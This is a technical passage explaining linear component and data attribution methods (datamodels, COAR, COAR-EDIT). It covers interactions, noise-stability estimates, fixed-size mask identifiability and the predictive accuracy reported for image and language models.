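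These weights are also related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of a part is its slope averaged over every q from 0 to 1. Different attribution scores average over different masks, but a linear surrogate uses the same weights for every mask.

Heidari and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses on problems small enough to test every case. They divided the training data into ten groups, recorded the output for all 1,024 combinations, and compared the exact attribution values with those from several fitted surrogates, including a linear one. On a standard activity-recognition dataset, their own surrogate, which includes interactions, came closest on every quantity they report. On a classifier that used the internal representations of a Qwen language model, with the labels flipped in three of the ten groups, a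 kernel method that allows for curved relationships was the most accurate.

### Redundant parts and parts that need each other

Two small examples show how much the error depends on the kind of interaction. In the first, two parts are redundant, so the output is 1 if at least one is kept and 0 otherwise. In the second, both parts are needed, so the output is 1 if both are kept and 0 otherwise. Suppose each part is kept independently with probability q = 0.9.

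For the redundant parts, the average output is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Removing one part changes the output only if the other is missing, which happens 10% of the time, so each weight is 0.1. The intercept is 0.99 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.81. If both parts are needed, removing one changes the output only if the other is present, so each weight is 0.9. The average output is then 0.81, and the intercept is 0.81 − 0.9 × 1.8 = −0.81.

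| Parts kept | Probability | Redundant: true output | Redundant: linear fit | Both needed: true output | Both needed: linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.81 | 1 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| only one | 0.18 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |
| neither | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |

When both redundant parts are removed, the fit still predicts 0.81, but the true value is 0. The mean squared error is 0.81 × 0.01² + 0.18 × 0.09² + 0.01 × 0.81² = 0.0081. The errors in the other case have the same sizes row by row, so its mean squared error is also 0.0081.

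The share of variance explained, however, differs greatly. The single effects contribute q(1 − q) times the sum of the squared weights. For the redundant parts this is 0.09 × 2 × 0.1² = 0.0018. Adding the error gives 0.0099, which is the variance of an output that equals 1 with probability 0.99. The fit explains 0.0018 / 0.0099, or 18%. If both parts are needed, the single effects contribute 0.09 × 2 × 0.9² = 0.1458, the total is 0.1539, and the fit explains 95%. The interaction is equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes from the single effects, which are much smaller when the parts are redundant.

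Repeating the calculation at other removal rates gives this:

| Removed at random | Redundant: weight of each part | Redundant: variance explained | Both needed: weight of each part | Both needed: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.99 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 18% | 0.9 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 67% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 95% | 0.1 | 18% |

So it makes little sense to call a network "approximately linear" without naming the removal rate. At low removal rates, a linear fit captures the effect of parts that need each other but largely misses that of redundant parts. With three redundant copies instead of two, a fit at 10% removal explains less than 3% of the variance. At 50% removal, the redundant pair and the pair that need each other have identical weights and identical Shapley values (0.5 for every part), so neither measure distinguishes the two pairs.

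The errors also go in opposite directions. Starting from the complete network, the fit at 10% removal predicts a drop of 0.2 from removing both redundant parts and a drop of 1.8 from removing both parts that depend on each other. The true drop is 1 in both cases. Anyone who uses the sum to choose what to delete will therefore underestimate the damage from deleting a part together with its backup.

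A linear fit can have a high overall score and still mispredict the effect of losing both members of a redundant pair. Suppose we add a third part to the pair that contributes 1 whenever it is present. At 10% removal, it adds 0.09 to the variance, all of it linear, so the fit now explains 92% of the total. Its prediction for losing the redundant pair is as wrong as before, but both members are removed in only one mask out of a hundred, so the error barely lowers the score. Shah and colleagues ablate 5% or 10% of the components at a time, which is the range where this can happen.

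### Estimating the linear share without fitting anything

The theorem would be of limited use if checking it meant computing 2^N coefficients. Saunshi and colleagues avoid this with noise stability, a measure of how similar the output stays when the mask is partly redrawn. The procedure goes like this:

1. Draw a random mask. Make a copy in which each entry stays as it is with probability ρ and is otherwise drawn afresh.
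2. Record the outputs for the mask and for its copy, and multiply them.
3. Average the product over many such pairs, and call the result h(ρ).

A rescaled entry and its copy have a correlation of ρ. For a product of k entries the correlation is ρ multiplied by itself k times, since every one of them has to survive. It follows that

h(ρ) = W₀ + W₁ρ + W₂ρ² + W₃ρ³ + …

where W_k is the sum of the squared coefficients over all sets with k members. W₀ is the square of the average output, W₁ is the part that a linear surrogate can explain, and everything from W₂ onwards is its error.

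At ρ = 0 the copy is a completely new mask, and h(0) is W₀. When ρ is small, the effects of pairs and larger groups almost vanish, so the slope of h at zero is W₁. At ρ = 1 the copy is identical to the original mask, and h(1) is the total. The error of the best linear surrogate is therefore h(1) − W₀ − W₁, which can be found without computing any of the surrogate's weights.

In the toy network at q = 0.5, h(0) is 7.5625, h(0.1) is 7.9056, h(0.2) is 8.26 and h(1) is 11.5. The parabola through the first three points has a slope of 3.375 at zero. Subtracting h(0) and this slope from h(1) leaves 11.5 − 7.5625 − 3.375 = 0.5625, which is again the squared pair effect.

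The method that Karchmer and colleagues restate also fits such a parabola at 0, ρ and 2ρ. The number of outputs it needs does not depend on N, whereas an ordinary regression needs more masks than it has unknown weights. But that number grows as 1/ε³ for an error of ε, so an estimate ten times as precise takes a thousand times as many outputs. The growth is this steep because finding a slope means dividing a small, noisy difference by a small ρ.

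If the output comes from training, each mask in a pair needs its own training run, so that the randomness of training cancels out on average. For h(1), this means training two networks on the same subset.

Comparing a surrogate's error on fresh masks with h(1) − W₀ − W₁ helps diagnose why it predicts poorly. If the error is well above this value, a better linear fit exists, and more masks or a better penalty should help. If the two are about equal, more masks will not help, and the surrogate needs interaction terms.

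Karchmer and colleagues use the same comparison to check whether datamodel weights are honest. Suppose a company pays people for their data in proportion to the weights, and secretly halves all the weights to save money. An outsider who tests the weights on random subsets might find a mean squared error of 0.22, but would not know whether honest weights would reach 0.022. The residual estimate gives the outsider an estimate of the lowest possible error to compare against. In their protocol, the company does most of the retraining and the outsider repeats a random, secretly chosen part of it. This reduces the outsider's computation from 1/ε³ to 1/ε², and it still does not grow with the size of the training set.

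Saunshi and colleagues estimated the residual for 1,000 test inputs. The normalized residual was below 0.1 for almost half of them, and the fit was worse for inputs near the classifier's decision boundary.

This is weaker evidence for linearity than it sounds. Their normalized residual divides the error by the average squared output, which includes the square of the mean, rather than by the variance. The redundant pair at 10% removal has a normalized residual of 0.0081 / 0.99, or about 0.008, even though the fit explains only 18% of the variance. Similarly, if the output for an input averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a constant prediction of 5, which ignores the mask, would have a normalized residual of about 0.01. Kang and colleagues divide by the variance, so their measure would give that constant a score of zero, meaning that it explains none of the variance.

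The same division may explain some of the trouble near the decision boundary. If the output is a margin, its average there is close to zero, so the denominator is small and the ratio rises even if the interactions are no stronger than elsewhere.

The theorem also doesn't explain why real networks should have small interactions. Ilyas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had very little justification for the linear form beyond the fact that it worked, and called the reason an open question. Saunshi and colleagues narrow that question to why the weight sits on small sets. Noise stability offers a partial intuition. If each entry is kept with probability 0.9 and otherwise redrawn, the correlation between an effect's original and new values is 90% for a single part, 81% for a pair, and only 35% for ten parts. So if an output hardly changes when a few parts are redrawn, little of its variance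 can come from interactions among many parts. Pair effects are much harder to exclude this way.

Even a large residual may come from only a few interactions. Kang and colleagues give the example of a review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". A sum of separate word effects credits both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment and misses that they work together as a double negative. An input of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, too many to fit one by one. Their method, SPEX, relies on the observation that few interactions matter and that those usually involve fewer than five words. It designs its masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions, so that each important interaction leaves a recognizable pattern in the outputs. In their tests on language models, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20% more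 faithfully than methods that score words separately.

### Thresholds, probabilities and margins

Some interactions come from how the experimenter records the output and have little to do with the network. Saunshi and colleagues show this with a threshold example, in which a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects by an exponentially large factor.

Suppose 100 training images support a prediction, and the recorded output is 1 if at least 50 of them are in the training set and 0 otherwise. Each image is kept with probability 0.9, so usually about 90 are present and one more or less makes no difference. An image matters only if exactly 49 of the other 99 are present. The probability of this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, which is also the image's weight in the linear fit. The weights of 51 images therefore add up to roughly 1.5 × 10⁻²². But removing those 51 leaves at most 49, so the output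 is always 0 and the true effect is practically 1. If the threshold stays at half, each additional supporting image multiplies the individual weights by about 0.6, so the mismatch grows quickly with the number of images.

With half of the images removed at random, the count is often near 50, and a linear fit explains 64% of the variance. Each weight is then about 0.08, so the fit predicts that removing all 100 images lowers the output by 8, although the output cannot fall by more than 1.

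If we record the number of supporting images minus 50 instead of a yes or no, the result acts as a margin. Each supporting image adds exactly 1 to it, whatever else is present, so the effects of groups add up. The earlier failure was therefore due entirely to the cut-off.

Probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem, because they flatten out near 0 and 1. For example, if a two-class classifier has a margin of −1 without either of two independent parts, and each part adds 3, the margin is 2 with one part and 5 with both. The corresponding probabilities of the correct class are 0.269, 0.881 and 0.993. Removing one part from the full model lowers the probability by 0.11, but removing both lowers it by 0.72, more than three times the sum of the separate drops, so the two parts look like backups for each other even though their effects on the margin simply add.

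This is a better argument for the margin than the bell-curve test that Ilyas and colleagues used to choose it, but it has limits. The margin removes the interactions created by the final step from scores to answers, but not those that come from redundancy inside the network, such as the interaction between the two ear filters. The margin can even add a kink, because its dependence on the parts changes abruptly when a removal makes a different wrong class the strongest.

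### What masks of a fixed size cannot determine

Saunshi and colleagues wrote about training data, but most of their argument does not depend on it. The expansion, the formula for the weights, the residual and noise stability require only that the output depend on the mask and that the mask's entries vary independently. They therefore also hold when the mask zeroes filters in a trained network. Karchmer and colleagues say that their protocol fits component attribution too. The findings on the 1,000 test inputs do not automatically carry over, because they describe how networks respond to losing training examples, and a trained network may respond quite differently to losing filters.

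Datamodels and COAR depart from the theory by using masks of a fixed size. For a large N, any two entries of such a mask are almost uncorrelated (the correlation is −1/(N − 1)), so most of the theory should hold approximately. But together, these small correlations keep the sum of all the entries constant.

Call this fixed sum K. Then for any number t and every mask in the experiment,

w₀ + sum of wᵢmᵢ = (w₀ − tK) + sum of (wᵢ + t)mᵢ

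If every mask has exactly K ones, adding t to every weight and subtracting tK from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. The original and shifted surrogates therefore fit the data equally well, and more masks of that size cannot distinguish them.

In the toy network, for example, if every mask ablates exactly one of the three filters, the margin is always 4. An intercept of 4 with weights of 0 fits these data perfectly, as do an intercept of 2 with weights of 1 and an intercept of −2 with weights of 3. For the complete network, these surrogates predict margins of 4, 5 and 7. The true margin is 5, but all three surrogates fit the data equally well, so the fit gives no reason to choose the one that predicts it.

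Differences between weights are unaffected, because t cancels. With masks of a fixed size, we can therefore determine which components matter more and the effect of ablating filter A instead of filter B, but not how much the output falls when A is ablated and nothing else changes. Subtracting averages does not solve this problem. A fixed-size mask that includes component i has room for one fewer of the others, so the subtraction measures component i relative to the average of the other components.

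The problem also appears in the datamodels paper. To relate least squares to the older estimator, Ilyas and colleagues code the entries of half-size subsets as +1 and −1. Each row then sums to zero, so the matrix they invert has no inverse. Their conclusion still holds, up to a negligible factor, if one picks the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit equally well.

For datamodels, the lasso gives a sensible value of t. Its penalty on the weights is lowest when t leaves as many of them above zero as below. If most training images are irrelevant to the photograph, this keeps the weights of the irrelevant images at zero.

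COAR has no such penalty, so the average weight depends on which of the equally good solutions the software returns. It is also less plausible that the average component of a trained network contributes nothing. If all components contributed equally, every mask of a given size would produce the same output, and weights of zero would fit perfectly.

The accuracy test for COAR cannot detect a wrong level either. Shah and colleagues compute a correlation for each photograph over masks that share one ablation fraction, so a change in t adds the same constant to every prediction, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Including the unablated network's output in the regression would correct the level with almost no extra computation. Since t has no effect on the fit to the other masks, least squares would choose t to match that output exactly.

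## COAR: the same regression on a network's components

COAR solves a special case of what Shah and colleagues call component modeling, the search for a simple function that predicts the effects of ablation.

In COAR, a component is any step with its own weights in the network's computation graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the input to the output. The same network has many valid graphs, some finer than others. For example, one can split a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, into blocks of attention heads, single heads or even single weights. A finer split gives a more detailed account but requires estimating more coefficients.

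Let f(C′) be the network's output on the chosen input after someone ablates the set of components C′, and let m be the matching mask. A component model is any function g for which g(m) is close to f(C′). It could be a decision tree or even another network. Component attribution is the linear case:

g(m) = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

This form is exact for a few models. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight and adds up the results. Its components are the weights, and zeroing one removes one term from the sum, regardless of the others. Deep networks are different because their components feed into each other. If filter 2 receives its only input from filter 1, ablating either filter has the same effect as ablating both, so the output depends on the product m₁m₂. A network with dozens of layers has a huge number of such products.

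### Zeroing weights and running the network

COAR first collects margins under random masks, restoring the zeroed weights after each run, and then fits an ordinary linear regression to them.

Shah and colleagues tried this on three image classifiers. Two of them, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, are convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers, and their components are convolution filters. Ablating a filter means setting all its weights to zero. These networks rescale each filter's output, so a zeroed filter still passes a constant to the next layer. The third, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses attention heads to exchange information between them. Its components are single rows of its weight matrices.

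| Network | Training data | Components | Ablation fraction | Components off in each mask | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 231 | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 1,136 | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 4,147 | 200,000 |

(The paper's appendices give slightly different figures for the first row, with 2,344 filters in one place and an ablation fraction of 5% in another.)

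COAR requires no training, so it takes far less computation than a datamodel, but still a lot. It computes the margin of each CIFAR-10 test image under 50,000 masks, which adds up to 500 million evaluations for all 10,000 test images. Shah and colleagues list this computation among the method's main limitations. They chose the masks at random for simplicity, and suggest that a better way of choosing them might require fewer.

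### How well the sums predict

Shah and colleagues tested the attributions on new masks. They computed a correlation for each image and averaged these correlations, so differences between easy and hard images cannot inflate the result.

When Shah and colleagues ablated 10% of ResNet-18's filters, as in the fit, the average correlation was 0.74. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. They describe this decline as graceful, and it is, but the correlations correspond to only 55%, 49% and 46% of the variance. For ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65 with 5% of the filters ablated, or about 42% of the variance.

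COAR is far from a complete description of these networks, but it did much better than the four alternatives in the paper, which also score each component and predict by adding up the scores of the components that remain.

**Leave-one-out.** Each component's score is its leave-one-out effect:

score of component i = output of the full network − output with only component i ablated

The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which must be a mistake. With that sign, a useful component would have a negative score, and keeping it would lower the predicted margin. The positive correlations in the paper only make sense with the sign used here.

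**Gradient times parameter** estimates the leave-one-out effect without ablating anything. It multiplies each weight by its gradient to approximate how much the output would drop if that weight were set to zero. A single forward and backward pass gives the scores of all components. The estimate is poor if the output doesn't change at a steady rate as the weight shrinks to zero. Suppose the output is 2s − s², where s is the strength of a filter and the trained network has s = 1. Switching the filter off lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at s = 1 is zero, so the filter's score is zero.

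**Neuron conductance** and **internal influence** both adapt integrated gradients, which finds the important parts of an input by adding up gradients along a gradual path from a neutral input, such as a black picture, to the real one. Neuron conductance counts only the part of this total that flows through a given component. Internal influence applies integrated gradients to one layer's output, treating it as the input to the rest of the network. Neither method aims to predict ablations, and both had low correlations in all three setups, so they are fairly weak baselines.

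Leave-one-out was the best of the four baselines on ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR. These correlations correspond to 12% and 42% of the variance explained.

Two of these baselines resemble common interpretability methods. Leave-one-out is close to activation patching, a standard way to find the components behind a behavior, and gradient times parameter is close to attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. Shah and colleagues point out that the patching methods change a component's activations (the numbers it passes on) instead of its weights, and usually record a different output. A weak result for leave-one-out in this test is therefore a reason for caution about patching scores, but it doesn't test them directly.

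### Why leave-one-out does worse

Leave-one-out gives the exact effect of removing a single filter, but adding up its scores does not reliably predict the effect of removing 1,136 filters at once.

Redundancy partly explains this, as with the two ear filters in the toy network. Leave-one-out removes only one component at a time, so the backup is always still there, while random ablation regularly removes both.

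A large network doesn't need strong redundancy for the scores to go wrong. Suppose that components interact only in pairs, and that the output contains a term bᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ for each pair, in addition to a term aᵢmᵢ for each component. If the masks ablate each component independently with probability α, then

leave-one-out effect of i = aᵢ + sum of bᵢⱼ over all j

COAR weight of i = aᵢ + (1 − α) × sum of bᵢⱼ over all j

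A filter's COAR weight and its leave-one-out effect differ by α times the sum of its interactions. An ear filter interacts with only one other filter, but each filter in ResNet-50 interacts with 22,719. If a filter has a leave-one-out effect of 0.01 and its interactions average −0.00001, they add up to −0.227, and 5% of that is enough to make its COAR weight 0.021 instead of 0.01. Interactions too small to notice individually can therefore reorder the whole list of scores.

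The effect of ablating a group can change sign depending on what else is ablated. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines a circuit, a small set of attention heads that researchers have identified as responsible for a task. Ablating all the other heads lowers the output by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. The paper notes that nearly every study in this field scores components one at a time and then uses the scores to choose sets.

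The comparison favors COAR because its weights come from random masks of the same kind as the test masks, whereas leave-one-out uses no such masks. COAR also used more runs: 100,000 on ImageNet, where leave-one-out on ResNet-50 takes about 22,700 per image. But the extra runs cannot explain the gap, because COAR still beat leave-one-out on ImageNet with 20,000 runs, slightly fewer than leave-one-out needs. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of COAR's ablations was enough to beat leave-one-out.

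### Other networks, and two language models

Shah and colleagues repeated the test on other networks and tasks. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.65 for a small vision transformer. It was 0.7 for a ResNet-50 that they had adapted to chest X-rays, with the logit for an enlarged heart as the output instead of a margin. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correlation was close to 0.7 with 3% of the components ablated. Average correlations were between about 0.6 and 0.8 on training images and on six artificially corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set.

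The simplest network may be the most instructive of these extra cases. It has one fully connected layer, classifies only 56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and had a correlation of 0.85. If its components are all in that layer, as the description suggests, they cannot feed into each other, and every logit is exactly a sum of their contributions. The margin is still non-linear, because ablation can change which wrong class has the highest logit, especially in a weak classifier where several classes have similar logits. So some of the error in the larger networks may also come from the margin rather than from how their components work together. Recording a single logit instead of the margin would be an easy way to check.

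For language models, Shah and colleagues treat predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) as classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class. They applied COAR to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 1,000 passages from TinyStories, a collection of synthetic short stories. The output COAR predicted was the correct-class margin averaged over all tokens in a passage. They split the model into 64,512 weight vectors and used 200,000 ablations, each removing 2.5% of the vectors.

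The second model, Microsoft's larger Phi-2, answered yes-or-no questions about passages from the BoolQ dataset and got 83.6% right. To keep the regression manageable, the researchers grouped its weight vectors into 55,552 blocks of ten. They used 100,000 ablations for each of 500 questions, again removing 2.5% of the components at a time.

| Components ablated in the test | GPT-2 on TinyStories | Phi-2 on BoolQ |
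|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 2.5% (as in the fit) | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |

GPT-2's scores are the highest in the paper, probably in part because its output is averaged over the many tokens of a story. Averaging evens out interactions that matter for only one word and leaves mostly the general damage that each missing component does to the model's predictions. Phi-2's output is a single decision, so there is nothing to average. The difference in scores therefore doesn't establish that GPT-2 is the more additive model.

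GPT-2 is also an exception to the pattern that predictions are best at the ablation fraction used in the fit, with its highest correlation at 1%. When fewer components are removed, two interacting components are less often missing together, so interactions contribute less to the variation in the output. For GPT-2, this seems to outweigh the mismatch with the fraction used in the fit.

### Too few ablations or the wrong form?

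A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. Since the ablated network gives the same output every time, the unexplained variance comes from estimation error due to using too few ablations and misspecification due to interactions that no linear function can express.

Shah and colleagues don't separate the two, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate is not theirs, and it assumes plain least squares and treats the interactions as random noise.

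Let v be the share of variance that the best possible linear function explains. With p coefficients and n ablations, least squares adds an estimation error of about r = p/(n − p) times the variance that this function leaves unexplained. The correlation on fresh masks should then satisfy

correlation² = v² / (v + (1 − v) × r)

For ResNet-18, COAR fits 2,307 coefficients, including the constant, to 50,000 ablations, so r is only 0.048. A correlation of 0.74 then gives v = 0.57. Unlimited ablations would raise the correlation only to 0.75. Of the 45% of variance that COAR leaves unexplained, about 43 percentage points come from misspecification and 2 from estimation error.

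We can check this estimate against a result from Shah and colleagues, who refitted the ResNet-18 attributions with a fifth of the ablations and report that the correlation fell from 0.7 to 0.65. Starting from 0.70, the formula predicts a fall to 0.63. The small gap suggests that the estimate is about right and that the formula slightly underestimates the correlation for small samples.

The other networks have far fewer ablations per coefficient, so estimation error could matter much more.

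| Network | Ablations per coefficient | Reported correlation | Estimated correlation with unlimited ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Phi-2 | 1.8 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

By this estimate, Phi-2's modest score is due almost as much to the small number of ablations as to interactions, and ResNet-50 is hardly less additive than ResNet-18. But the last column is probably too optimistic for the three larger networks. On ImageNet, COAR beat leave-one-out even with 20,000 ablations for 22,720 filters. With fewer ablations than coefficients, infinitely many linear functions fit the data perfectly, and plain least squares usually predicts very badly when the two numbers are close. The software, a package called fast-l1, must therefore have constrained the coefficients somehow. "L1" is the name of the lasso's penalty,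 although the regression formula in the paper has no penalty. Small samples harm a constrained fit less, so the true limits would lie between the last two columns. For ResNet-18 this makes almost no difference.

The 45% figure is also slightly too high because it comes from squaring the average correlation instead of averaging the squared correlations. If the correlations for individual images have a standard deviation of 0.1, the unexplained share is 44%.

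At 10% ablation, more than two fifths of the variation in ResNet-18's margins therefore cannot be explained by any linear function of the mask. The noise-stability method of Saunshi and colleagues could measure this share directly.

### How much to ablate

The ablation fraction determines how much COAR damages the network. If the fraction is too large, the ablated network no longer behaves like the original, and the coefficients describe only the damaged network. If it is very small, each component is ablated in few masks. At 10%, each ResNet-18 filter is off in about 5,000 of the 50,000 masks, but at 1% it would be off in only about 500.

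Shah and colleagues decided what fraction of components to ablate by checking how much accuracy the network lost and whether its outputs on different images still correlated with the original outputs. Ablating 1% of the components did little harm. Ablating 15% lowered the accuracy of both ResNets considerably but not that of the vision transformer, so the right fraction depends on the architecture. They chose 10% for ResNet-18 and 5% for the two ImageNet models. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it optimizes for keeping the network intact, and the output isn't necessarily closest to additive at the same fraction.

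They also fitted two sets of attributions for ResNet-50, one ablating 5% of components and one ablating 10%, and tested both over a range of ablation fractions. The 5% fit predicted small ablations better, and the 10% fit predicted large ones better. If the network were additive, the two fits would agree apart from estimation error. Interactions between components would produce this pattern, because each weight is an average over the masks used in the fit.

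### Halving instead of zeroing

Zeroing is a drastic intervention, so Shah and colleagues also tried halving the ablated components' activations. For ResNet-18, the outputs stayed close to the originals even when 30% of the filters were halved. The attributions reached an average correlation above 0.75 for most ablation fractions between 1% and 40%, a much wider range than zeroing allows.

It makes sense that a gentler intervention is easier to predict. Suppose the output contains a product of the strengths of two filters. Halving both filters instead of zeroing them cuts their separate effects roughly in half but cuts the effect of their interaction to a quarter, so the interaction is smaller relative to the separate effects.

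Shah and colleagues found that the coefficients fitted to halving filters pointed in similar directions to those fitted to zeroing them, and also predicted the results of zeroing. This matters because a surrogate that described only half-strength filters would be of little use. They conclude that the two interventions change the output in a similar way. The evidence supports this for the ranking of masks, but not for the size of the effects. If halving a filter lowers the output half as much as zeroing it, a surrogate fitted to halving will predict only half of the drop from zeroing, and the correlation will not reveal the error because it does not depend on scale.

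### What the coefficients look like

The coefficients can also describe images and filters, in addition to predicting the effects of ablations. Shah and colleagues took random ResNet-50 filters and looked up the images on which each had its largest coefficients. One filter's images showed purple flowers, and another's showed watch faces. Some filters had several unrelated groups of images, which fits earlier findings that a single component often helps represent several concepts.

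They also compared photographs of celebrities by their full lists of coefficients. The nearest neighbors of a photograph tended to share its background, hair color or accessories, and sometimes showed the same person in another pose. They didn't score these matches or compare them with those from simpler ways of finding similar images, so the examples are only illustrations. Still, the examples make it less likely that the coefficients are just artifacts of the regression.

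### Successors with attention heads and image generators

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication of COAR on newer models. It applies COAR's regression to the attention heads of ten models that answer questions about pictures, to find the heads that carry information from the image to the text. Each model's task was to name the main object in a photograph.

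Their ablation is more selective than zeroing weights. For each ablated head, they replaced its input from the image with an average over 100 other images, so the head kept working but received no information about that photograph. They rescaled the output so that 0 corresponds to ablating every head and 1 to the intact model. For each photograph, they ran 10,000 ablations, each on a random 75% of the heads. They used 80% of these ablations to fit a linear function with the elastic net, a relative of the lasso, and the other 20% to test it.

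They first ablated single heads and learned very little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the ten models, no head accounted for more than 5% of the output in 80% of the cases. The regression did much better, explaining more than 77% of the variance on average across all ten models, with correlations above 0.88.

That is clearly better than the 55% for ResNet-18, but the two figures were measured under different conditions. Each of Kim and colleagues' surrogates describes a model with three quarters of its heads cut off from the image, and at that rate the effects of redundant heads look almost additive. For two components that can fully replace each other, a linear fit explains 86% of the variance if each is off 75% of the time, but only 10% if each is off 5% of the time. Kim and colleagues write that ablating many heads at once mitigates the interactions between them, but it would be more accurate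 to say that it exposes backup heads by creating masks in which the heads they normally stand in for are missing.

Their results suggest that such backups are common. They ranked the heads by coefficient. Starting with all heads ablated, they counted how many of the top heads they had to restore to recover 80% of the output. Then, starting with the intact model, they counted how many of the top heads they had to ablate to bring the output below 20%. The second number was much larger, and the gap widened in larger models. If the heads' effects were additive, the two numbers would be the same.

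On both measures, the regression needed fewer heads than single-head ablation or a ranking by how much attention each head pays to the image. It worked best when more than half of the heads were ablated. The coefficients for the original question were also similar to those for nine rewordings of it, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 (1 means the same direction). The method took 0.81 hours on a graphics processor for each photograph with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

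That much computation is impractical for image generators, which run the same network many times to produce one picture. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, therefore kept COAR's linear form but dropped the regression. To estimate how each weight of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, contributes to a concept such as "parachute", they multiplied the weight by its gradient, which is one of the baselines that COAR outperformed.

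This choice is reasonable because zeroing one weight changes a network much less than zeroing a whole filter, so a gradient is more likely to predict the result. Nguyen and colleagues checked the scores against 1,000 random ablations of a small portion of the weights and found that they correlated well with the actual changes. But a gradient should work best for small ablations, so this is weak evidence that the scores would predict the effects of larger ones.

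### Beyond a linear function

The correlations fall as the ablation fraction moves away from the one used for fitting. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the linear form may not be expressive enough, and they suggest trying decision trees or kernel methods, which predict the output for a new mask from the outputs for similar masks. The 45% of variance left unexplained at the fitted fraction is a stronger reason to try them.

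*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) compares linear and kernel surrogates on a related problem, attributing a model's performance to its training tasks. The kernel surrogate had lower error at every share of the available subsets used for fitting, from 20% to 80%.

Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) criticize COAR and similar methods for assuming that effects add up. In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, they replace the linear function with a small neural network. They study classifiers that identify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. Their "components" are the particles in the input, not parts of the classifier. They slightly change the particles' measured values 50,000 times for each jet, fit a surrogate to the changes in the classifier's output, and calculate the interactions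 between particles from the surrogate's derivatives with respect to two or three particles at once.

On 10,000 fresh nudges, the surrogate typically explained 99% of the variance for a classifier called Particle Transformer, and it explained about 85% to 88% for a standard eight-layer transformer. These figures are high, but the effects of small nudges are much easier to predict than the effects of switching something off. Laatu and colleagues also do not report how well a linear function would have done on the same data, so it is unclear how much the interactions improved the predictions.

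Their surrogates also involve at most 32 particles. ResNet-18's 2,306 filters form about 2.66 million pairs, 53 times the number of ablations COAR used. A version of COAR with pairwise terms would have to assume that only a few of those pairs matter, as SPEX does for the words of a text, and then find them.

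## Removing components chosen by their COAR scores

COAR's correlations all come from removing components at random. But someone who wants to change a network would use the scores to choose which components to remove, for example the filters behind a particular mistake. These components have the most extreme scores, and a surrogate that predicts random removals well could still mispredict the effect of removing them. Ilyas and colleagues checked this for training images by removing those with the largest weights and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones. For components, Shah and colleagues instead tested whether removing the chosen ones changes a network's behavior as intended.

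### From scores to a list of components

Their procedure, COAR-EDIT, starts with two small sets of inputs. The target inputs are those on which the network should behave differently, and the reference inputs are those on which it should stay the same. To make a classifier forget the class "chain-link fence", Shah and colleagues used ten pictures of such fences as targets and 50 random ImageNet pictures as references. The procedure then has four steps:

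1. Fit a COAR surrogate for every input in both sets.
2. For each component, compute

 τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R)

 where μ_T and μ_R are the component's average weights on the target and reference inputs, σ_T² and σ_R² are the variances of those weights, and n_T and n_R are the numbers of inputs.
3. To lower the margins of the target inputs, ablate the k components with the highest τ. To raise the margins, ablate the k components with the lowest.
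4. Choose k by trying several values on validation data.

The formula is the two-sample t statistic, which statisticians use to test whether two groups have the same average. It gives high values to components whose weights are much larger on the targets than on the other examples. Suppose a filter has an average weight of 0.30 on the ten fence pictures and 0.05 on the 50 others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both sets. Its τ is 7.2. A filter with averages of 0.60 and 0.50 and the same standard deviations matters more for fences, but its τ is only 2.9 because it matters almost as much for the other pictures.

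There are about 10^30 ways to choose eight of ResNet-50's filters, but additivity reduces the search to sorting the filters by score, as it did with training images. Shah and colleagues say that they wanted to find out whether the scores are useful, and that ablation alone is probably not the best way to edit a network.

### The five experiments

| Goal | Components removed | Accuracy on the targeted kind of input | Cost elsewhere |
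|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a single ImageNet error | 3 filters in one example | wrong → right | median loss of 0.2% |
| Forget "chain-link fence" | 8 filters (0.04%) | 66% → 20% | no loss overall |
| Help the worst group in Waterbirds | 210 filters (0.9%) | 64% → 83% | no loss overall |
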